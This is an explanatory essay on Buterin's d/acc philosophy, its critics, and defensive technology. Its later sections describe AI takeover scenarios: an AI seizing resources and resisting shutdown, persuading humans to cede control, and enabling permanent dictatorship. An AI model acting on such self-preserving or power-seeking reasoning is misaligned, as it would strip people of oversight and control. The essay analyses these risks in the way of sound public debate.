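# Vitalik Buterin's "My techno-optimism" (2023) and the idea of d/acc

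## The 2023 debate and Buterin's case for choosing technology's direction

Vitalik Buterin posted *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words, on his website on November 27, 2023. In it he argues that people should accelerate technology selectively, a position he calls d/acc. The d stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential (favoring some directions over others). Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company or government controls it. He has also directed part of a 2021 cryptocurrency windfall to research on Covid and other airborne diseases.

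### What Buterin was answering

On October 16, 2023, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Andreessen (2023) begins by arguing that economic growth has three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep growth going. In his account, inventors learn from free markets what people want and get paid for supplying it. He borrows the philosopher Nick Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" for markets and technology working together, and he expects the machine to spiral upward forever. He also holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused.

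Andreessen objects to anyone who would slow this down. He writes that slowing AI leads to deaths it could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder". The ideas he lists as enemies include sustainability, tech ethics, risk management, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something equally final) and the precautionary principle, the rule that society should hold back a technology until someone shows it to be safe. He thinks people who hold such ideas suffer from resentment. In *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, published in Fortune, Meyer (2023) replied that risk management and tech ethics need not stop anyone from building, since they help society choose how to progress. Meyer hoped for other optimistic manifestos that would be shorter and propose a less fundamentalist way to reach the same goal. Buterin's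 manifesto, which was twice as long as Andreessen's, appeared six weeks later.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement for making technological progress, including AI, as fast as possible. It began among acquaintances on Twitter. Know Your Meme traces the name to May 31, 2022, when the user swarthy proposed it in a joking exchange about inventing a philosophy and published a newsletter defining it the same day. The movement's best-known voice was the physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he introduced e/acc to his followers as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, are at the top of Andreessen's list of "patron saints".

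That July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) gave the movement a theory based on physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Following the physicist Jeremy England, they write that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy from its surroundings, and that life and intelligence both result from this tendency. They treat capitalism as a larger intelligence of the same kind because it sends resources to whichever firms and groups use them well. They argue that regulators, who see only part of a chaotic system and work with crude models of it, cannot do as well. They therefore favor leaving each new technology to the market and speeding up the whole process. The two founders add that e/acc has no particular loyalty to biological life as the carrier of intelligence.

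Even if the laws of physics favor civilizations that use more energy, it does not follow that anyone should promote them. A commenter on the notes by Beff Jezos and bayeslord compared this reasoning to a doctor's refusal to treat a woman's cancer because her body will nourish the ecosystem.

Buterin sets aside e/acc's arguments from physics and describes the movement as an appreciation of what technology has done and a wish to have more of it sooner. He shares much of this view. He thinks US drug regulators hold treatments back for too long, citing delays in approving Covid tests and malaria vaccines. He disagrees with the movement about AI and its enthusiasm for military technology. He argues that this enthusiasm makes sense only for someone willing to bet that the dominant power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

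The dispute at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began ten days before the essay appeared. On November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that the nonprofit board governing the company was removing Sam Altman as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, according to ifeng Tech's *OpenAI's former CTO recalls Altman's removal* (2026), and he had his job back within five days. The term e/acc began to reach a wider public through this episode, as Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* recounts.

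Buterin treated the affair as part of the argument over whether AI was moving too fast. He also saw it as a warning about governance, because the board, which he counted as five people, had acted on secret information and refused to explain itself. (OpenAI's announcement listed four directors besides Altman and the departing chairman, Greg Brockman.) Later evidence supports the complaint about governance better than the link to AI's pace. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for a committee of the reconstituted board, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old directors had acted without a full inquiry and without hearing Altman's side. It also found that they acted because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

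The public has only the company's summary of the law firm's review, as Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board as law firm's review rips* (2024) reported. Testimony from 2026 complicates that account a little. Mira Murati, OpenAI's technology chief at the time of the firing, said under oath that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that company lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, reported that Murati did not believe he was telling the truth. So at least Murati's mistrust of Altman extended to safety procedures, even if the board did not fire him for building too quickly.

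### The essay's order and its three pictures

Buterin opens with the benefits of technology and the harm done by delaying it, and treats the environment as the hard case. He then argues that AI differs from earlier technologies, sets out d/acc, and applies it to physical infrastructure, biology, computer security and public information. Next he asks what to do about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost all mental work. Toward the end he explains to e/acc supporters, libertarians, public health advocates and others why d/acc should suit them, and he closes with a defense of humanity.

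"My techno-optimism" presents three pictures of the future near the top. The caption for the anti-technology view reads "safety behind, dystopia ahead", and the one for the accelerationist view reads "dangers behind, utopia ahead". Buterin's own picture has dangers behind and several paths ahead, some good and some bad. The first picture implies that people should stop or turn back, and the second implies that they should run ahead. Buterin's implies that staying put is unsafe, and that running helps only if people have picked the right path.

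### Large benefits, costly delay and the question of direction

Buterin agrees with the accelerationists on more points than he disputes. He thinks technology has very large benefits, and his main evidence is a chart of life expectancy since 1900 in eight countries and in Africa. The chart dips during the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward, but the long-term rise is much larger than any of these dips. He credits that rise to better food, sanitation, medicine and infrastructure.

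The chart is strong evidence that the last century went well for human survival, but weaker evidence of why. Two days after the essay came out, Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, wrote *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), in which he points out that new norms and forms of organization, such as voting and civil rights, produced much of human progress. A record of past deaths also cannot reveal a kind of disaster that has never happened before, which is what people who fear superintelligence have in mind.

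If the coming decades bring gains on the same scale, each year of delay means more deaths. Buterin observes that a world with chips in nearly everything would have looked utopian in 1945, and he suggests that biotechnology could advance as far in the next 75 years as computing did in the last 75. Because the sectors of an economy depend on one another, he considers it risky to slow even one. He also thinks arguments for restraint have a bad history. He writes that the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s, the idea that population and industry would exhaust the Earth's resources, helped inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India.

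Andreessen could agree with all of that, but the two disagree about technology's direction. Buterin argues that some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others, and that some can reduce the harm others do. Two societies could therefore invent at the same speed with very different results. He adds that people have to choose the direction deliberately, because maximizing profit will not automatically lead to the right one. This last claim is his main argument against Andreessen, and he supports it with environmental history.

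### Version N and version N+1

Buterin admits that climate change is the major exception to the record of improvement. He does not expect it to cause human extinction, but he cites studies in which it causes a hundred million excess deaths by the end of the century, and a worst case in which the poorest countries lose up to 25 percent of GDP. He takes hope from how earlier environmental problems turned out. Version N of a civilization's technology often causes a problem that version N+1 fixes, though he insists that the fix does not come by itself.

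Buterin credits several environmental successes to deliberate, coordinated effort, and he rejects the idea that an "inexorable" techno-capital machine produced them. London's air pollution was even worse in the late 19th century, when people accepted it, than in the Great Smog of 1952, and it has since fallen greatly. He saw the end of a similar change in China, where the smog in 2014 was heavy enough to shorten lives by an estimated five years or more. By 2020 the air there often seemed as clean as in many Western cities. The ozone layer is recovering because governments made agreements such as the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap and good, he argues, because decades of public concern about the climate led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research.

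Some of Buterin's examples support his argument better than others. The ozone layer is the strongest, since governments acted by treaty rather than leaving the problem to the market. Solar power is a more mixed example because, by Buterin's own account, companies helped fund it, so public purpose worked partly through the market. For London, he cites the fall in pollution but not the laws or inventions behind it. Andreessen could use that decline to support his own view, because he argues that advanced societies clean up their environment while stagnant ones ruin it. The examples show that deliberate effort mattered, but not how much markets would have achieved without it.

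### Objections to the pattern

If Buterin is right that the pursuit of profit leads technology in the wrong direction, somebody has to change what is profitable. Nielsen complains that the essay never specifies how. He regards safety as a public good, which markets undersupply because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. One of his examples is a price on carbon, a known remedy for a related problem. The other is the Covid vaccines, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

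In his manifesto, Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus for the finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of its economic value, and he takes this as proof that innovation is a form of philanthropy. By Nielsen's reasoning, the same figure is a cause for concern, because investors have little reason to fund a protective technology if nearly all of its value goes to other people. Buterin offers a partial answer. He wants culture and public discussion to steer builders, and he would accept government intervention where culture fails. He also urges developers to build things that are both profitable and good for humanity. But he doesn't specify what a government should tax or subsidize, or what a company should do when the protective product loses money.

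Nielsen also warns against equating technological progress with human progress, since progress sometimes means giving up a technology. He lists asbestos, the insecticide DDT and the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, and he thinks people are rather good at abandoning dangerous products even when large industries depend on them. The CFC case is awkward for Buterin because it is his own best example, and a large part of version N+1 was to stop using version N. "Accelerate" is an odd word for that, but his broader argument still holds because the treaty was a deliberate choice of direction.

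Timing is a harder problem, because there may be only one try with superintelligence. A commenter on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk is a regular subject, observed that people fixed the problems of smog, acid rain and ozone loss after years of living with the damage. If one version of a superintelligence can kill everyone quickly, nobody will be left to build the next version.

Another commenter replied that this depends on how much an AI gains from extra computing power. If effectiveness rises with the base-10 logarithm of computing power, for example, a runaway system with a million units scores 6 and an older, reliable one with a hundred thousand units scores 5. The runaway system has ten times the computing power but is only a fifth more effective, and people who still control most of the computers and weapons could make up the difference. If effectiveness rose in direct proportion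 to computing power, the runaway system would be ten times as effective and the defenders would probably lose. The commenter believed that the algorithms of the time showed diminishing returns, but granted that a different algorithm might not. The argument also depends on the older AIs staying on their owners' side.

Nielsen extended the worry beyond AI in an update the next day. He described a "governance feedback loop", similar to Buterin's pattern, in which worse threats prompt stronger responses. He argued that the loop could fail if there are "recipes for ruin", meaning technologies that could threaten civilization and that almost anyone could make once the knowledge existed. Ignorance might be the only defense against them.

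Buterin responds to the problem of a single try by treating AI as an exception. He grants that pessimists about the printing press, the telephone and the airplane turned out wrong on balance, but he puts AI in a much smaller class, as a new kind of mind that may overtake humans. He writes that a nuclear war, an artificial pandemic or the worst climate change would leave some islands of civilization that could rebuild, while a superintelligent AI that turned against humanity might leave no survivors. He thus accepts that the problem applies to superintelligence. His answer does less to address Nielsen's concern, because a recipe for ruin need not involve AI, and survivors of an engineered plague would still have to rebuild in a world where the recipe was known.

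## What d/acc means: defense, decentralization, democracy and differential development

Buterin arrives at d/acc by rejecting two other answers to dangerous technology: trusting the dominant military power, as e/acc does, and handing the technology to a few trusted people. He complains that too many plans of the second kind give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that it will act wisely. His example, recent at the time, was OpenAI's board. Both answers depend on somebody powerful behaving well, and d/acc is his attempt at safety that doesn't. He thinks it would be worth having even if the fears about AI turned out to be largely unfounded.

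### The four d's

For defense, Buterin asks whether a technology makes it easier to attack people or to protect them. He uses "attack" broadly, for anything that goes against people's interests and that they feel a need to react to, including scams as well as invasions. Decentralization means that the protection should work without a large central actor running it. In a LessWrong discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, apparently quoting Buterin, describes a preference for defenses that "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. Democracy covers tools that help large groups make decisions together. Differential development means that people should choose which technologies to speed up relative to others.

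Differential development is the oldest part of d/acc. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that nobody can block a lucrative technology forever, but that people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, he wanted defenses against dangerous nanotechnology to exist before many powers could attack with it. Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 Oxford paper that Buterin recommends. They distinguish technologies that make a risky technology safer, technologies that defend people against it, and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less risk. Solar power, which Buterin cites as an environmental success, is a substitute for coal rather than a defense against it, so his examples include more than defensive technologies.

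Buterin adds a concern about who holds power. A worldwide surveillance system that caught bioterrorists could pass Bostrom's test because it would reduce a terrible risk, but it would fail Buterin's because whoever ran it could use it against everyone else.

### Why defense is supposed to support freedom

Buterin argues that a world that favors defense has fewer deaths and less destruction, and is also freer, because communities that can hold off an invader have more room to govern themselves. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons (provinces) hold much of the power, voters decide major questions by referendum, and many people do not know who the president is. He attributes the country's survival to good political strategy and its mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, societies stayed out of reach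 of any state. His contrasting example is the Eurasian steppe, which has no such barriers to protect defenders.

These examples illustrate the claim more than they test it, since mountains have also sheltered warlords. Castles fit the claim especially poorly, because they were excellent defensive technology and the lords who owned them used them to dominate the people outside. In a follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), Buterin specifies that he wants defense like that of Switzerland or Zomia, not that of feudal lords and their castles. Defense therefore supports freedom only when ordinary people control it, so he needs decentralization as a separate condition.

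His other argument comes from Gitcoin Grants, a program he advised that funds public goods in the Ethereum community. Gitcoin used quadratic funding, in which a shared pool tops up private donations so that the number of donors matters more than the size of their gifts. The formula adds the square roots of the donations and squares the sum. A hundred people who give $1 each earn their project 100² = $10,000, while one person who gives $100 earns it (√100)² = $100. In practice, the organizers scale the amounts to fit the pool.

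In the fourth round, some of the top earners were Twitter influencers whose work other members thought was harmful. Those members could fund something else, but they couldn't register an objection. Buterin notes that a perfectly neutral system of this kind would fund both sides of a war. For the fifth round he proposed negative contributions, which would let a member pay $1 to reduce one project's funding and send the money to the others, but lots of people hated the idea.

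He sees this as one example of a general problem. Groups without a central authority can reward people fairly well, but their attempts to punish can resemble mob justice, so even democratic organizations often leave punishment to a board. One unpopular funding round is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and members may simply have disliked this particular design. Still, the argument explains why defense and decentralization belong together. If people can protect themselves, they have less need to decide who deserves punishment. Better blocking tools mean fewer fights over censorship, and faster vaccines mean less reason to go after people who spread a disease. Buterin grants that this approach has limits, since people don't want to wear body armor all the time.

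### Physical and biological defense

Buterin divides defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits. The world of atoms covers large-scale physical protection and biology. He splits the world of bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is.

For physical protection, Buterin prefers resilient infrastructure to missile shields. He argues that most deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts and initial radiation, and that tools for living without long supply chains are hard to turn into weapons. He cites Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected during the war, as an example already in use. One company owns Starlink, however, so it is defensive but not very decentralized.

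*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a response posted on LessWrong, turns this into the general objection that a large group can build everything a small group can, and more. Solar panels look like a decentralized technology because a household can own one, but only a large organization can manufacture them. The objection is right about production, but it matters less for a household in an emergency, because a panel keeps working after the factory closes, while a Starlink terminal is useless if the company cuts the connection.

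Buterin has put money behind the idea in biology. Balvi, a fund that grew out of his 2021 cryptocurrency windfall, requires its projects to be open source. It has supported vaccines, very cheap molecular tests and EPIWATCH, which scans public data for early signs of epidemics. Buterin wants a system that detects an outbreak automatically and gets a vaccine to people around the world within a month, perhaps as a nose spray that local factories can make. Cleaner indoor air would slow the disease in the meantime.

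Improving air quality fits d/acc unusually well. Buterin compares it to the 19th-century engineering that defeated cholera by cleaning the water supply. Filters and ventilation work against both natural and engineered germs, without requiring anyone to obey a mandate or find the culprit. Not having to find the culprit matters because, as he notes, the maker of an artificial plague could stay anonymous, which weakens any threat of retaliation. He thinks a "medium amount of funding" could build such defenses, but he gives no figure.

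### Cyber defense and the passport example

Cyber defense covers cases where the attacker is obvious, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet. Buterin considers computer security poor but better than its reputation. Hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency are available to anyone who can hack the owners' wallets, yet most of it has remained safe for over a decade. He also shows how weak defenses can centralize power. Email has no good protection against spam, so a few big providers now handle most of it, and people who run their own mail servers struggle to get their messages delivered.

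A website that wants to keep out fake accounts faces a similar choice. It can demand identity documents, which costs its users their privacy, or it can let a big company vouch for people. Buterin's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. His example is a citizen who proves her nationality from a digital passport. One common design works like this:

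1. The government stores her details on the passport's chip and adds a digital signature. Only the government can produce that signature, but anyone can check it with a public key.
2. Her phone reads the chip. It does not send her details to the website.
3. The phone checks the signature and the nationality itself. It also combines her passport data with the website's name and scrambles the result into a short tag.
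4. The phone produces a proof that it did all this correctly, and sends the website only the proof, the nationality and the tag.
5. The website verifies the proof in a fraction of a second. If she tries to open a second account, the same tag appears and the website refuses her. On another website her tag would be different, so the two sites cannot match their records.

The website learns that a unique citizen has signed up, but not which one, so she doesn't have to trust the website or its contractors. The method still depends on the government, which could issue false passports. A government that keeps copies of the passport data could also recompute her tags and identify her, unless the design mixes in a secret that only she holds.

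When Buterin wrote his essay in 2023, thousands of people had used Zupass, an application of this kind, for tickets to an Ethereum conference. By January 2025, such proofs were in use in government identity systems and social media, according to *d/acc*.

### Info defense and Community Notes

Misinformation is harder to defend against because people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin calls protection in such cases info defense, and his favorite example is Community Notes on Twitter, now X. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. The system favors notes that people with different political views find helpful over notes that are merely popular.

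A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose 400 people, 300 from camp A and 100 from camp B, rate two notes on the same post.

| | Camp A finds it helpful | Camp B finds it helpful | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 270 of 300 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 280 |
| Cross-party note | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 240 |

The partisan note wins on total votes, 280 to 240, because camp A is larger. If the system instead scores each note by its support in the camp that likes it less, the cross-party note wins, 60 percent to 10 percent. Camp A cannot change that result by recruiting more members, because extra votes from A don't raise the partisan note's score in camp B.

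The real system has no list of camps and infers them from how people have rated earlier notes. In its basic form, it models each rating as μ + i(user) + i(note) + f(user) × f(note), where μ is the average rating, i(user) is how generous the user is, and i(note) is how helpful the note is in general. The product of the f terms is large when the user and the note lean the same way. That product accounts for most of the partisan note's popularity in camp A, so the note's general helpfulness stays low. The system publishes a note only if its general helpfulness is high enough.

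Agreement between opposing sides suggests that a note is persuasive, but it does not guarantee that the note is true. An accurate correction will not appear if one side refuses to accept it. That may be an acceptable limitation in disputes where there is no judge everyone trusts.

Buterin admits that he is "shoehorning" some of these tools into the idea of defense. Pol.is, for example, finds points of agreement among groups that otherwise disagree, but it does not protect anyone from an attacker. Buterin calls this "democracy acceleration" and suggests using such tools to govern institutions, including those that work on AI. Democracy thus covers the decisions that a group still has to make together, which defense does not address.

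### Sorting offense from defense

d/acc assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. Buterin accepts that this classification will be imperfect. He says that nuclear weapons favor attack but nuclear power is neutral, and that a technology may play different roles over different periods. He compares "defense" to "freedom", which people still value even though they disagree about whether high taxes reduce it or increase it by relieving poverty.

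The reply works when the unclear cases are few or unimportant. It is enough to justify paying for air filters, but it is less useful for a missile shield, which protects a country's cities but also lets its government attack others with less fear of retaliation. Software that finds security flaws is an even harder case, because people can use the same program to fix flaws or exploit them. In such cases the result depends on who gets the tool first and who acts faster, and we can't determine either by labeling the technology defensive or offensive.

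AI may also work against several of the d's at once. A LessWrong commenter, apparently the computer engineer Wei Dai, sympathized with the essay but doubted that human effort could overcome AI's own tendencies. The commenter argued that manipulating a person is a straightforward optimization problem, while teaching an AI to protect people from manipulation seems much harder. A manipulator can measure success by whether the victim pays or votes as intended, but a protector first has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion. The commenter also expected AI to favor large organizations, because copies of one AI can coordinate more easily than thousands of employees can, and so could profitably run much bigger parts of the economy.

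The commenter's third worry is that AI could speed up invention while leaving people no wiser about what to do with the results. Researchers can train AI on science and technology because those fields have answers to check against, and philosophy mostly doesn't. Dai, who has written elsewhere about AI's weakness in philosophy, wants more philosophers to explain such problems to AI researchers. Little in Buterin's four domains would help, apart from tools for collective decisions, and those combine the judgments people already have.

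Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI pessimist, raised a related doubt in the discussion of *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*. If defensive AI naturally stays ahead, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why did nobody build it beforehand? One missing product does not prove that defense must lose, but it is a fair objection to anyone who expects protective technology to arrive on time without special effort. Buterin's own rule that fixes do not come by themselves also implies that such effort is needed.

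Buterin conceded part of this in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He agreed that there is some truth to the saying that AI centralizes and crypto decentralizes. He also called it a fair criticism that his defensive projects would take too long if transformative AI were five years away. He replied that he gives some weight to timelines of five, fifty and five hundred years, and that people who want to buy time should know what they would use it for.

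### Cyber defense in 2026

Events have tested the idea most directly in computer security. AI models have become good at finding flaws in software, and attackers may use them before many defenders have protected themselves. Even if that happens, it would not show that attack has a lasting advantage.

Buterin expects defenders to have the advantage over attackers in the long run. In an essay that ChainCatcher published in translation as *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (2026), he treats AI's skill at finding software flaws as a severe but temporary problem. He disagrees with people who think that defenders can no longer hold an advantage online, or that the only remedy is to stop publishing source code. His hope rests partly on formal verification, in which a programmer states what the software must do as a mathematical theorem, and a program such as Lean checks every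 step of a proof that the code does it. Unlike testing, which only samples a program's behavior, a proof covers every possible input. The method is decades old but was too laborious for most software, and he expects AI to write the code and the proof together.

The method suits software that is complicated inside but has a simple purpose. One of Buterin's examples is the STARK, a type of cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. The software is intricate, but it has to guarantee only that if it accepts the claim that program P turns input x into output y, then either the claim is true or somebody has broken the hash function it relies on. Users could check a proof of this guarantee automatically and read only the guarantee instead of the code.

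Others have since moved in the same direction. In Lorica's *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, discusses how AI is making formal verification more accessible. According to TWiT's *What Is Formal Code Verification and Why Does it Matter* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code generates proofs about compiled code, the form of a program that a machine runs.

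Buterin also lists failures of verification. A proof covers only the properties its writers specify and the code they include. In 2011, researchers found that a verified compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, could produce faulty output because its specification left out a size limit. In November 2025, a partly verified cryptographic library gave different keys and signatures on different machines because of a fault in a part that nobody had finished verifying.

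It also relies on assumptions about mathematics. One theorem Buterin cites shows that an eavesdropper who could break the key exchange in the messaging app Signal could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. If that problem turns out to be easy, the messages are no longer safe, even though the theorem is still true.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They described no immediate threat to the public and said the flaws do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the middle of 2027. Correct code would not have protected against these mathematical flaws, but having replacement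 standards available helps.

Buterin is less sure that the replacement is safe from AI. In October he warned that AI-assisted mathematics could weaken lattice-based cryptography (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). That family includes ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum standards. He advised developers to rely less on vulnerable methods and told cryptocurrency owners not to rush their funds into new wallets. The December flaws make his fear harder to dismiss, though they do not confirm it.

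The companies helped defenders by finding the flaws early, which gave defenders time to move. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government first, consulted it on what to disclose, and are withholding their methods. Publishing everything could have armed attackers before anyone had switched. But everyone else, including the people who maintain public blockchains, now has to trust two companies and one government about a danger they cannot examine. Defense and decentralization conflicted in this case, and Buterin's essay gives no rule for choosing between them.

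## Why AI is an exception, and the paths Buterin considers for superintelligence

Buterin says in "My techno-optimism" that his defensive tools could make the coming century safer and freer, but he concedes that they do not settle what to do about superintelligence. An AI that can outthink everyone who maintains a defense may find a way past it. He compares the arrival of such an AI to the origin of life and to humans overtaking monkeys. He fears that it could lead to extinction, a comfortable life as the AIs' pets, or a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow.

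### Extinction, life as pets and permanent dictatorship

Buterin's argument about extinction starts from the premise that a superintelligence could have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the AI is more likely to reach it if it gathers resources and keeps itself safe. AI researchers call this instrumental convergence. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a threat to the AI because they might try to switch it off. Programmers could try to give it the goal of loving and protecting people, but Buterin says nobody knows how to do this in a way that would still work once the AI encounters an unexpected situation.

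Buterin calls this a speculative hypothesis and warns against trusting stories with many steps. Accounting for the number of steps lowers the estimated risk but doesn't eliminate it. If the story has four steps and each is 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. At 50 percent a step, it is about 6 percent, which is still high for the end of humanity. Buterin takes the argument seriously because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. This suggests critics have found no decisive error in it, but is little help in estimating how likely each step is.

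Buterin also considers a future in which superintelligent AIs are friendly. He asked people to name any depiction of a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, and the most common answer by far was the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by Iain Banks. Its humans are healthy and comfortable, and most choose to live for about 400 years, but superintelligent machines called Minds run everything. Buterin objects that even humans who seem to be doing something important are usually carrying out a Mind's plan, and he concludes that humans in the Culture are the Minds' pets.

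In *Star Trek*, by contrast, starship computers take orders from human crews. Buterin thinks this arrangement could last perhaps a decade. The machines would know more and think better than the humans giving the orders, so any civilization that let its machines decide would outcompete one that didn't. The machines might also persuade humans to give up control. He asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old, and guesses that most adults could talk the child into signing a paper to free them.

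Nielsen replies that computers play chess far better than humans do but have not taken control of chess. This shows that greater skill does not automatically bring power. But people play chess for its own sake, and organizers can ban computer help without losing anything. A company or an army that bans such help may lose to a rival that allows it, and Buterin's argument depends on that kind of competition. A chess program also has no wish to be free, and the comparison with the child's slave works only if a superintelligence would want freedom or need it for some other goal.

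AI could make dictatorship easier even if it has no goals of its own. Buterin cites a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Rulers of large empires could not watch everyone and had to delegate to local officials, so people kept some practical freedom even under a bad emperor. Modern transport made distance less of a protection in the 20th century, and Buterin fears that AI will remove the limit on rulers' attention. He notes that OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and thinks similar tools could let 500 people, or a board of five, keep a whole country under their control.

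Rulers have also needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. Buterin credits such individuals with preventing nuclear wars, letting the Berlin Wall open and saving lives during the Holocaust. He quotes the blogger 0xAlpha, who writes that leaders have always had to give their soldiers some justification for a war, even a false one, whereas a robot army needs none. If surveillance also reaches everywhere opponents might regroup, the regime could last forever.

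Serving willing customers is easier than controlling unwilling subjects, so a dictator would probably need more people than the OpenAI comparison suggests. The argument about soldiers is harder to answer, and it complicates the problem of extinction, because one remedy for AI turning on humanity is to build AI that reliably obeys its owner, which a dictator would also want.

### One global project

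According to Buterin, many people who worry about AI end up proposing something close to a small world government. One such plan is a "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC, a single international body that would build the most advanced AI. Another is a "pivotal act", in which an AI takes one action that leaves humans in charge of a safer world. With no rivals to race against, a single project could take its time over safety, which might well reduce the risk of extinction. But putting one project in control would concentrate power, making permanent dictatorship possible, and would not by itself keep humans from becoming pets.

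Buterin's main practical objection is that people don't trust any particular institution with the job. On each of three platforms, he ran three polls asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or see everyone wait ten years. The group was a company in one poll, a government in another and an international body in the third. A majority chose the delay in all nine polls, and by at least two to one in seven.

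Chance is an unlikely explanation. If opinion were evenly split, nine independent random samples would all favor delay only once in 512 tries. But the polls were small and self-selected, and many of the voters presumably followed Buterin, whose audience probably distrusts central authority more than most people do. The same people may also have voted in several polls. The results are decent evidence that people in his circle dislike an AI monopoly no matter who holds it, but not of what the wider public thinks.

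The polls also didn't specify who would enforce the delay. Buterin writes that only a powerful world government could stop every small group from building superintelligence on its own computers. If so, the delay that voters preferred might require an institution much like the ones they rejected. He suggests that banning extremely advanced AI and requiring developers to publish the models still allowed might be more popular than licensing a few companies. That would spread the benefits more evenly, but someone would still have to enforce the ban.

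### Many competing AIs

Opponents of a global project often prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many companies and people develop many AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. Buterin doubts that this balance would hold, though if it did, it would be the best protection against a single dictator.

His evidence comes from Ethereum, where thousands of computers run the network using several independently written programs, called clients. If most of them ran the same client, a bug in it could disrupt the whole network. A client called Prysm once had more than 70 percent of the network, but its share fell below 45 percent after community members pressed one another to switch. Buterin concludes that decentralization is possible but takes constant, deliberate effort, because many markets tend toward monopoly.

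Keeping power balanced was easier in Ethereum than it would be in AI. Ethereum's members could see that everyone was safer if Prysm's share shrank, and those who switched gave up little. A company with the best AI would have to give up money and power. Buterin adds that AIs may improve themselves, letting the strongest pull ahead quickly, and that once AIs are stronger than people, nobody will be able to restore the balance.

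Whether the leading AI pulls away from its rivals depends on how self-improvement works. Suppose one AI has an ability of 1.2 and a rival has 1.0. If both improve by the same percentage each month, the leader stays 20 percent ahead. If each AI's percentage grows in proportion to its ability, the leader reaches 30 by the time the rival reaches 5. Buterin offers no evidence about which pattern is closer to the truth, so his argument that polytheistic AI is unstable gives reason to worry but doesn't prove that it must fail.

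Even a stable balance among many AIs would leave much of the problem unsolved. The AIs could keep one another in check and still treat humans as pets, and each additional developer adds another chance of a fatal mistake. In *d/acc*, Buterin also criticizes people who want decentralized AI but neglect defense. He argues that if attacking remains easier than defending, the world either lives with a constant risk of catastrophe or accepts a permanent ruler who promises protection.

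### Merging humans with AI

Buterin calls his preferred path a "happy path", though he does not claim to have invented it. It begins with tools that improve human thinking instead of replacing it. Most AI image generators in 2023 took one instruction from a person and did the rest. He would prefer an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist and the AI take turns revising a draft. He also cites the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to divide an AI into separate parts, such as one that makes plans and one that carries them out, with people giving feedback in between.

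Buterin thinks this approach lets people catch an AI that is heading toward a terrible outcome, because they take part in each decision. He also thinks it gives developers something to build and sell, whereas the AI safety movement mostly tells them to stop.

Buterin thinks hand-operated tools will not be enough against an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people do. He therefore sees the next step as brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a computer. He expects them to cut the delay in communication between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. Later, people might improve their brains through biology or upload their minds to run as software on a computer. An uploaded person could survive an attack by keeping backups.

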